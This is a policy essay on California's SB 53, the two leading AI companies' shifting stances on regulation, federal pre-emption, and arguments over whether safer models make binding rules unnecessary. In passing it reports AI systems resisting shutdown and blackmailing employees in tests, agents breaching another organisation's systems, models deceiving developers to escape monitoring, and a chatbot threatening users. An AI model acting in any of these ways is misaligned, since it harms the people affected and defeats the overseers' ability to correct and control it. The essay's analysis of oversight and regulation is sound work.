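After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, opposition to regulation weakened at two of the leading AI companies. Anthropic endorsed California's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, in 2025. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, supported it once it was law, and in 2026 asked for stricter rules. This suggests that safer models were not the reason for these companies' earlier opposition, which should otherwise have grown as the models improved. Meanwhile, other parts of the industry spent heavily to block state laws, mainly citing cost and competition.

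### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, and he based it on a June 2025 report by experts Newsom had convened after vetoing the first. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

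The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the law a "very light-touch approach". The law requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for how well they must manage them.

| | SB 1047, as amended in August 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Follow the framework the developer has written |
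| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Fines | 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, then 30%, generally only after harm | Up to $1 million per violation, even without harm |

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. It is a tenth of the first fine that SB 1047 would have set for a model that used $100 million of computing power. But the state can impose SB 53's fine more easily, because a company breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. SB 53 therefore allows a mild form of enforcement before any harm occurs, which opponents had fought in 2024.

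Legislators had weakened the bill to meet objections. According to the committee, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who reports a danger has no protection under this law. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

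### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, such as publishing safety frameworks and system cards. Anthropic used this claim about company practice to show that the law was workable.

Anthropic also warned that without a law, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes. Five months later it withdrew its own pledge to pause, partly because of competitors with weaker safeguards. SB 53 would not have prevented this, because it lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

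When Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, he said tests of Claude 4 had found responses such as "resisting being shut down or blackmailing employees". He thought other large companies could do the same testing, because Anthropic had done it while growing fast. He had worried that SB 1047's tests would be too rigid and soon out of date. He also liked that SB 53 treated small companies differently, because Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

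Anthropic was the only frontier developer the committee listed as supporting or opposing the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for amendments. They argued that the revenue threshold would miss dangerous models from small companies, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what a small company could build. They also called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive and wanted companies to have 60 days to correct violations. In the passages the committee quoted, they did not argue that newer models were safer.

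### OpenAI's proposal to count other commitments

OpenAI had sent Newsom a different proposal in August 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. He pointed out that OpenAI had just announced it would sign the Code. The company had also agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, on testing its models for national security risks.

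Lehane used OpenAI's promises to other governments to ask for lighter duties in California, and did not mention a safer model. His argument resembles the one in OpenAI's 2022 white paper to the EU, in which the company asked for an exemption based on its protective measures.

Under the letter's wording, a company could have counted as compliant in California just by signing, before anyone had checked whether it kept its promises elsewhere. OpenAI would have qualified almost immediately. Californians would also have lost information, because developers give their safety plans to EU officials privately, while SB 53 requires developers to publish them. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, makes this comparison, though it notes that SB 53's disclosures are less detailed.

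Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because some require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good reason to leave such testing to CAISI. But SB 53 required companies to publish their plans and results; it did not require California to test models. A state can require publication without having any secret information.

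His other arguments were about competition. He wrote that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese companies, and compared those rules to burdens on California's aerospace industry during the Space Race. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state laws could slow innovation "without improving safety". That claim is about the laws and doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's models were getting safer.

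SB 53 adopted a narrower version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if it is at least as strict. KQED linked to a Politico report that said OpenAI and others appeared to have had input on the September amendments, so OpenAI may have influenced the bill without supporting it.

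### The campaign to override state laws

While California debated SB 53, many technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from passing such laws. After the Senate removed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill in July 2025, House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but DC Journal reported that they backed away. President Trump's executive order that December ordered legal challenges to state AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous.

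Companies also spent on elections. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that leading AI firms had launched several super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums, to oppose state AI rules and support sympathetic candidates. The most prominent, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million. Meta followed with its own committees. $100 million is 100 times the maximum fine under SB 53, so the donors were presumably worried about more than the cost of complying with that law.

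Supporters of pre-emption mostly gave economic reasons, which don't depend on whether models have become safer. *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (Broadband Breakfast, May 2026) reported that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for a single federal standard, which supporters argued would reduce compliance costs and encourage innovation. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that a patchwork of laws could disrupt AI at a time "very critical" to American competitiveness.

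The federal proposals of 2026 varied widely in what they would have replaced state laws with. On 20 March the White House published a framework that included pre-emption and asked Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. That same month, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would have overridden state laws only where they conflicted with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

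In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page House draft that would have put a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development but still let states regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have faced stricter federal duties than those in SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), licensed auditors would have checked every six months whether companies followed their safety plans. Fines would have been up to $1 million per violation per day.

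A developer that supported this draft would have accepted audits that California had just dropped, but the federal audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

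The two members then introduced the FRONTIER Act. Trahan proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand, and Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes pre-emption by Congress as now far less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

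On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's own agents had done this to Hugging Face a month earlier. The attack did not trigger any disclosure rule in SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

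The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this clearly increases catastrophic risk. In September 2025, legislators amended the bill to satisfy opponents and limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Those concessions may have created part of the gap that OpenAI later wanted California to close.

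OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, including common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting. He wrote that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acted. He called this "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress later turns into national law.

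Lehane announced OpenAI's support for several California bills that had passed the legislature and awaited Newsom's decision. SB 813 would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would set registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors. As Lehane described them, both bills regulate the assessors, and he did not mention any requirement in either for frontier developers to hire one. OpenAI could therefore support them at little direct cost, although having approved assessors would make it easier for legislators to require audits later.

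Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before but had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities", the clearest explanation the company gave for its change of position. He described new safeguards, such as closer monitoring of Astra, the company's most capable model, but concluded that work inside individual companies "will not be enough".

Lehane also listed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws OpenAI had supported. According to The Next Web, both have stronger requirements than California's SB 53. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 required companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. That version also set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

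His list also included SB 53, but he did not mention that OpenAI supported that law only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on the bill, called a similar statement in the August post "a little funny". He still welcomed the request, because many policymakers did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release.

OpenAI continued to oppose some rules. In December 2025 it urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works were in a model's training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). The company's representative pointed to its agreements with news organisations. In the September 2026 post, Lehane also wanted federal rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and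 to exempt most openly released models.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the White House Accord

By November 2026 Anthropic had given members of Congress its own draft federal law. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes duties to test models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. The draft would go further than SB 53 by requiring outside evaluators to regularly review each of the largest developers and to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

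The draft would also limit the government's power to stop a model. Other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend one, and the Commerce Department could block one only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic had a direct interest in this limit. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration had imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw public access to some of its models. In the same bill, Anthropic was asking for stricter federal duties and for pre-emption of some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

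The administration preferred promises to binding rules. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so signing it does not show that a company would accept the same duties if they were law.

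### Why did OpenAI and Anthropic accept more regulation?

In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for more binding rules, even though Anthropic reported better behaviour in several new models over this period. This is evidence against the idea that safer models drove opposition to regulation. The evidence is limited because the models also became more capable and some of them broke into other organisations' systems, which would have made it difficult for a company to argue in August 2026 that its models were now safe.

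SB 53's lighter duties help explain why Anthropic endorsed it. In 2024 Anthropic had criticised detailed technical requirements, which SB 53 left out. The lighter duties do not explain OpenAI's change of position, because OpenAI did not support SB 53 while it was a bill and later asked California to make it stricter.

OpenAI's wish to avoid differing state laws was more consistent. OpenAI had asked for federal rules instead of SB 1047 in 2024, and it sought a single standard in both its 2025 letter and its idea of reverse federalism. If states were going to legislate anyway, OpenAI had good reason to encourage them to pass similar laws. But this explains only why it wanted uniform rules, which could have been weak.

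Some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems. Kimura argued that the cost of extra monitoring could become a "moat" protecting established developers, though he added that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had written that its own new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the rules would give established developers little protection if they covered only a few large companies, as OpenAI proposed. They would mainly affect competitors such as Anthropic, Google and xAI, which can afford them, and a smaller company would face the cost only once it approached the frontier.

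Public opinion also favoured regulation. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cited polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. Crowell & Moring reported one exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. That poll came after OpenAI had changed its position, so it can show only that the pressure existed by then.

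Supporting federal rules may also have carried little immediate risk. A week after Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance of a law before the midterms was nearly gone. OpenAI took a greater risk with the California bills, because they needed only Newsom's signature to become law.

Concern about capabilities fits the timing and content of OpenAI's requests best. Soon after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, the company asked for monitoring during training and for prompt notice to organisations whose systems a model had entered. But the attack also embarrassed OpenAI, giving it a reason to be seen supporting stricter rules whether or not its leaders had become more worried. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies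 now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws.

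## Does safer model behaviour make binding rules unnecessary or premature?

Safer model behaviour is a weak reason to do without binding rules. A high refusal rate shows how one model responds to one set of requests, but doesn't show whether the developer will keep up its precautions or whether its next model will be dangerous. The immaturity of safety science is a better reason to be cautious about binding rules, though it is mainly an argument against laws that prescribe particular techniques.

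Developers and their allies used parts of four arguments in their lobbying. The table gives a strong version of each.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Existing safety work is enough | Developers already test their models and restrict dangerous uses. Newer models refuse more harmful requests, and an unsafe product would cost its developer customers. | A law would add costs but little safety, so it is unnecessary. |
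| Present models cannot do the feared harm | A law's costs begin at once. Its benefits begin only when some model can do the harm, and none yet can. | Legislators should wait for evidence of danger. |
| Rules would delay safety improvements | Developers make models safer through frequent changes. Paperwork or approval before each change would slow this down. | Binding rules could make models less safe. |
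| Safety science is too young | Nobody yet knows which precautions work best, and statutes are hard to amend. | A law passed now would lock in poor methods. |

### Is existing safety work enough?

Voluntary safety work makes a law unnecessary only if it works against the most serious harms, continues under competitive pressure, and covers every developer that could build a dangerous model. Better refusal rates are weak evidence of even the first condition, because total harm can rise while a model's failure rate falls.

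The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, describes the effectiveness of companies' safety frameworks as uncertain. Developers typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk in these frameworks, unlike risk managers in aviation or nuclear power. The experts also found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks.

Competition makes it harder for good practice to last. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explained that a developer does not bear the full cost of the harm its models cause to others, so the market will probably lead it to spend too little on safety. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that when one company weakens its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, partly because of competitors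 with weaker safeguards, fits this pattern.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence on the other side, since it paused training and held back a planned model at some disadvantage to itself. But outsiders had little basis for counting on this in advance, because the company's safety policy left it free to act otherwise. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of that policy, concludes that the public cannot rely on it to avoid harm from OpenAI's systems.

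One company's good practice also does not restrain its competitors. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how quickly AI capabilities can spread. Within a week of Meta announcing its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted the weights online in breach of Meta's terms. The next month, Stanford researchers used LLaMA to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600, although later research suggested that such imitations do not match the original.

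The more companies can build a dangerous model, the more likely it is that at least one will fail to keep adequate safeguards. Suppose there are ten such companies, and each has a 95% chance of keeping adequate safeguards for a year. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. These numbers are invented, and a law would not raise the probability to 100%, because companies can break laws. But unlike voluntary promises, a law can put pressure on the companies least interested in safety.

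Anderljung and colleagues called industry self-regulation "an important first step" but thought it unlikely to provide enough protection. Two of the paper's six main authors worked at OpenAI, which published the paper on its website two months after Altman testified to the Senate. Other contributors worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper did not state their employers' positions, and not every contributor endorsed every claim. Even so, people with inside knowledge of voluntary safety work helped write a paper arguing that governments needed to go further.

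*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models while they are in use and rates self-regulation the weakest. Several of the measures it considers need a trusted outside party to certify them, which companies cannot supply themselves. The rating follows partly from the paper's definition of self-regulation as having no independent certifier. Companies could hire a certifier voluntarily, but they could also dismiss it. The paper finds that self-regulation has an advantage for one measure, keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring.

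### Can legislators wait for evidence of danger?

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should go beyond existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as part of a varied group that wants strong evidence before governments make major commitments.

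Legislators can write better rules if they wait until they know more. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) discusses the trade-off between acting early and waiting as the "evidence dilemma", a term from the international report: early action may entrench weak measures, while delay may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Waiting to regulate is safe only if the danger becomes visible before it does great damage and legislators then act quickly. The EU was slow, taking about five years from proposing the AI Act to enforcing its rules for general-purpose models. In 2023 Amodei expected a serious biological risk within two to three years, so a legislature that started work only when that risk appeared could have been several years late.

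A clean safety record can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 28% chance of failure, nine successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. AI's record is even harder to interpret, because each new model differs from the last, and years without a catastrophe mostly show how earlier models performed.

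Legislators also aimed many of these rules at later models. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because such capabilities can appear unexpectedly and developers can fail to detect them. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. According to Schuett and colleagues, no system that advanced existed in mid-2024.

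Even some opponents of SB 1047 acknowledged that it was aimed at future models. R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* stated that the bill would not ban any existing openly released model, but objected that it would gradually phase out such models near the frontier. That objection is serious, but evidence about whether current models are harmless does not settle it.

The limits of present models are a reason not to impose heavy duties on them now. Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring licences for the AI systems of 2023 could be too burdensome, and would have reserved licensing for activities with evidence of potential large-scale harm. Legislators can attach the heaviest duties to a threshold and move it as evidence accumulates. During the dispute over SB 1047, Anthropic proposed letting a state agency raise the computing threshold to exclude models that proved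 less risky.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), organisations that support openly released AI, wanted California to ease its rules as AI "proves not to cause" critical harms. This is reasonable for models that people have used widely for years, but it is a poor basis for exempting a new model with capabilities those models lacked.

### Would rules delay safety improvements?

The risk that a law would delay safety work justifies rejecting it only if the delay would do more harm than the law would prevent by stopping unsafe releases, and no reasonable redrafting would remove the delay. In 2022, OpenAI itself proposed exempting safety updates, which suggests that redrafting can often help.

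Anderljung and colleagues recommended a "lightweight" risk assessment before large updates and the ability to withdraw a model at short notice. Combined with such an exemption, these measures would let developers make small fixes quickly while putting some check on bigger changes. Updates that improve both a model's refusals and its abilities would be difficult cases, but a law could treat them as large updates.

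Two of Anthropic's complaints about SB 1047 also concerned delay or distraction, and legislators could address both by changing the text. Anthropic thought the short deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people responding to them, and SB 53 later eased this problem. Anthropic also warned that the bill could be read as preventing outside testing of a model until someone had tested it, which clearer wording would have fixed.

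Anderljung and colleagues warned that rules could burden research on reliability and safety, worsening the problems they were meant to solve. They urged governments to keep the burden as small as possible, especially for organisations with fewer resources. Exempting updates would not fully remove this burden, because any time a small safety team spent on compliance would still be taken from research.

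Rules that discouraged developers from openly releasing future models could also slow research, according to the coalition letter that R Street published. The letter said openly released models had played an "essential role" in safety research and in interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Exempting safety updates from the rules would not solve this problem, because researchers need access to the model itself. A law could encourage developers to give researchers access under secure conditions, but fewer people would be able to study the model than if it were released openly. The letter did not estimate how much research would suffer, or weigh that loss against the danger of publishing a model whose safeguards anyone could remove.

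### Is safety science too young to write into law?

In its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic compared safety policies to "wet clay" and feared that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor practices for years. For example, it said that training a frontier model may take several months, so a developer cannot fully describe at the start every test it will run at the end.

The argument that binding rules are premature holds only if the law specifies methods or results that nobody yet understands well enough. For example, a developer cannot honestly promise that its model is free of a risk it cannot reliably measure. Before the August amendments, parts of SB 1047 came close to setting such requirements. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face objected that developers would have to identify tests sufficient to show that a model would not cause critical harm, and to certify outcomes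 that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify".

Many other duties don't depend on knowing which precautions work. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that weak scientific evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

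Their distinction needs refining, because immature science is a strong objection to some process regulation, such as a law that limits how developers work by requiring a particular training technique. Legislators need to distinguish between prescribing a precaution and requiring a developer to disclose what precautions it takes and how well they work.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that they say would produce evidence, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute for AI safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, reached a compatible conclusion. It used comparisons with internet policy, consumer products and energy to argue that governments must often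 make policy under uncertainty, and it emphasised transparency and third-party auditing.

Scholars of regulation have proposed flexible rules for the same reason. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and recommend management-based regulation, in which a company must plan for and control its own risks and a regulator oversees that work. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad legal principles, such as a duty to develop frontier AI safely, and have regulators and outside parties supervise developers closely. They would add more specific rules as knowledge improved.

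Schuett and colleagues accept most of the immature-science argument's assumptions: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are best placed to improve them. They still favour binding law because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. A sceptic of regulation would have to challenge that assumption, but Anthropic told California legislators that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

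Flexible rules also have drawbacks. They give developers less certainty and are more expensive to enforce, and critics can call the same law both too vague and too demanding. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face complained that SB 1047's phrase "reasonable assurance" was open-ended, and also that its requirement to name specific tests was too demanding. A more precise definition would have reduced uncertainty but increased the risk of writing the wrong method into law.

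Some of the flexible duties are also weaker because the science is immature. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but may not be able to judge whether those tests would detect a dangerous capability. Early audits would therefore be a better check on a company's honesty than on its models' safety. They would still be useful, because legislators and the public have no other way to verify what developers tell them.

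Coglianese and Crum stress that a leash protects people only if someone holds it firmly. A regulator that depends on companies for its information may struggle to do this. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of complex evidence. Flexible rules therefore need officials with enough expertise to question what a company tells them.

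### Can anyone know that practice is sufficient if the science is immature?

The claim that existing safety work is enough conflicts with the claim that safety science is too new to base laws on, because nobody can be confident that current precautions are sufficient without knowing which ones work. A legislator who hears both claims should ask how developers know that their safeguards are adequate.

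A company could answer that a combination of measures can work even if nobody knows which of them matters, just as a patient can recover on two medicines without learning which one helped. But the patient's recovery is evidence that the treatment worked. The lack of an AI catastrophe is weaker evidence that safeguards work, because early models may have been unable to cause one. Safeguards also face harder tests as models become more capable.

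Anthropic made moderate versions of both claims in its 2024 letter, but did not conclude that a law was unnecessary.

The best reply to the conflict is that companies will improve their safeguards faster without a statute, even if the present ones are not good enough. A company can rewrite its policy within weeks of finding a mistake, while a legislature may take years to correct a law. Since everyone is likely to make mistakes, the argument goes, it makes sense to leave decisions to whoever can correct mistakes fastest.

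*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) supports part of this reply. It uses the EU's AI Act to argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary, because regulators and companies need room to work out what broad requirements mean in practice. Settling the details too early could stop them from learning. But the paper describes learning under a binding law, so it supports flexible legislation more than no legislation.

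Trial and error also works only when people survive the errors and learn from them. A developer can safely learn from a chatbot that insults a user, but not from one that helps start a pandemic. Other companies may learn nothing from an incident unless someone publishes what happened. Casper and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

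A company with flexibility can weaken its policy as easily as improve it. SB 53's requirement to publish and justify changes would not stop a company from lowering its standards, but the public would find out.

Insurance is another way to learn about risk without detailed statutes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurers could gather this information and experiment with different requirements for developers. Insurers have a reason to do this only if developers are likely to be held liable for harm. According to the paper, this is unlikely for some harms involving many AI systems, because a court may be unable to trace the harm to one developer. Private insurance might therefore need stronger liability law to work, and that law would itself be a binding rule.

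### Does it cost little to make existing practice compulsory?

If developers already do what a law would require, the law should add little burden. Leufer used this reasoning against OpenAI's white paper, and Wiener used it against opponents of SB 1047. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about their 15 measures. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments.

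The best argument against making voluntary policies binding is that a policy changes when a court can punish a company for breaching it. A company can set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy, admit weaknesses and revise it whenever staff find a better method. Once a broken promise can lead to a fine, lawyers have a reason to make the promises narrower and vaguer, and employees may become reluctant to record their doubts.

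There is evidence that liability can have this effect. Casper and colleagues quote a warning to companies from the legal website FindLaw that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later help someone sue them. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 appeal decision, as an example of how a company's internal communications about risk can count against it in court.

However, they draw the opposite conclusion from opponents of regulation. Companies already face lawsuits, so they have a reason to avoid writing down dangers even without a new AI law. A duty to document risks and show the records to outsiders would make it harder for them to stay silent. Turning existing practice into law can therefore make companies more or less candid, depending on whether the law requires them to record problems or only punishes them for what they have recorded.

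SB 53's publication duties encourage candour, but a company that promises less in its framework is less likely to break the law. Legislators could counter this by setting minimum standards for the contents of frameworks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a company's documents with those of its peers, which would make an unusually thin policy risky after an accident. The deterrence approach that Anthropic proposed for SB 1047 relied on a similar threat.

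Companies may also fear that disclosing information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that legislators would then be acting on evidence, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy want. This is a good reply when the evidence is sound, but early safety tests are easy to misread. Developers therefore have a reasonable case for publishing their own interpretation alongside the results, but a weaker one for keeping the results private.
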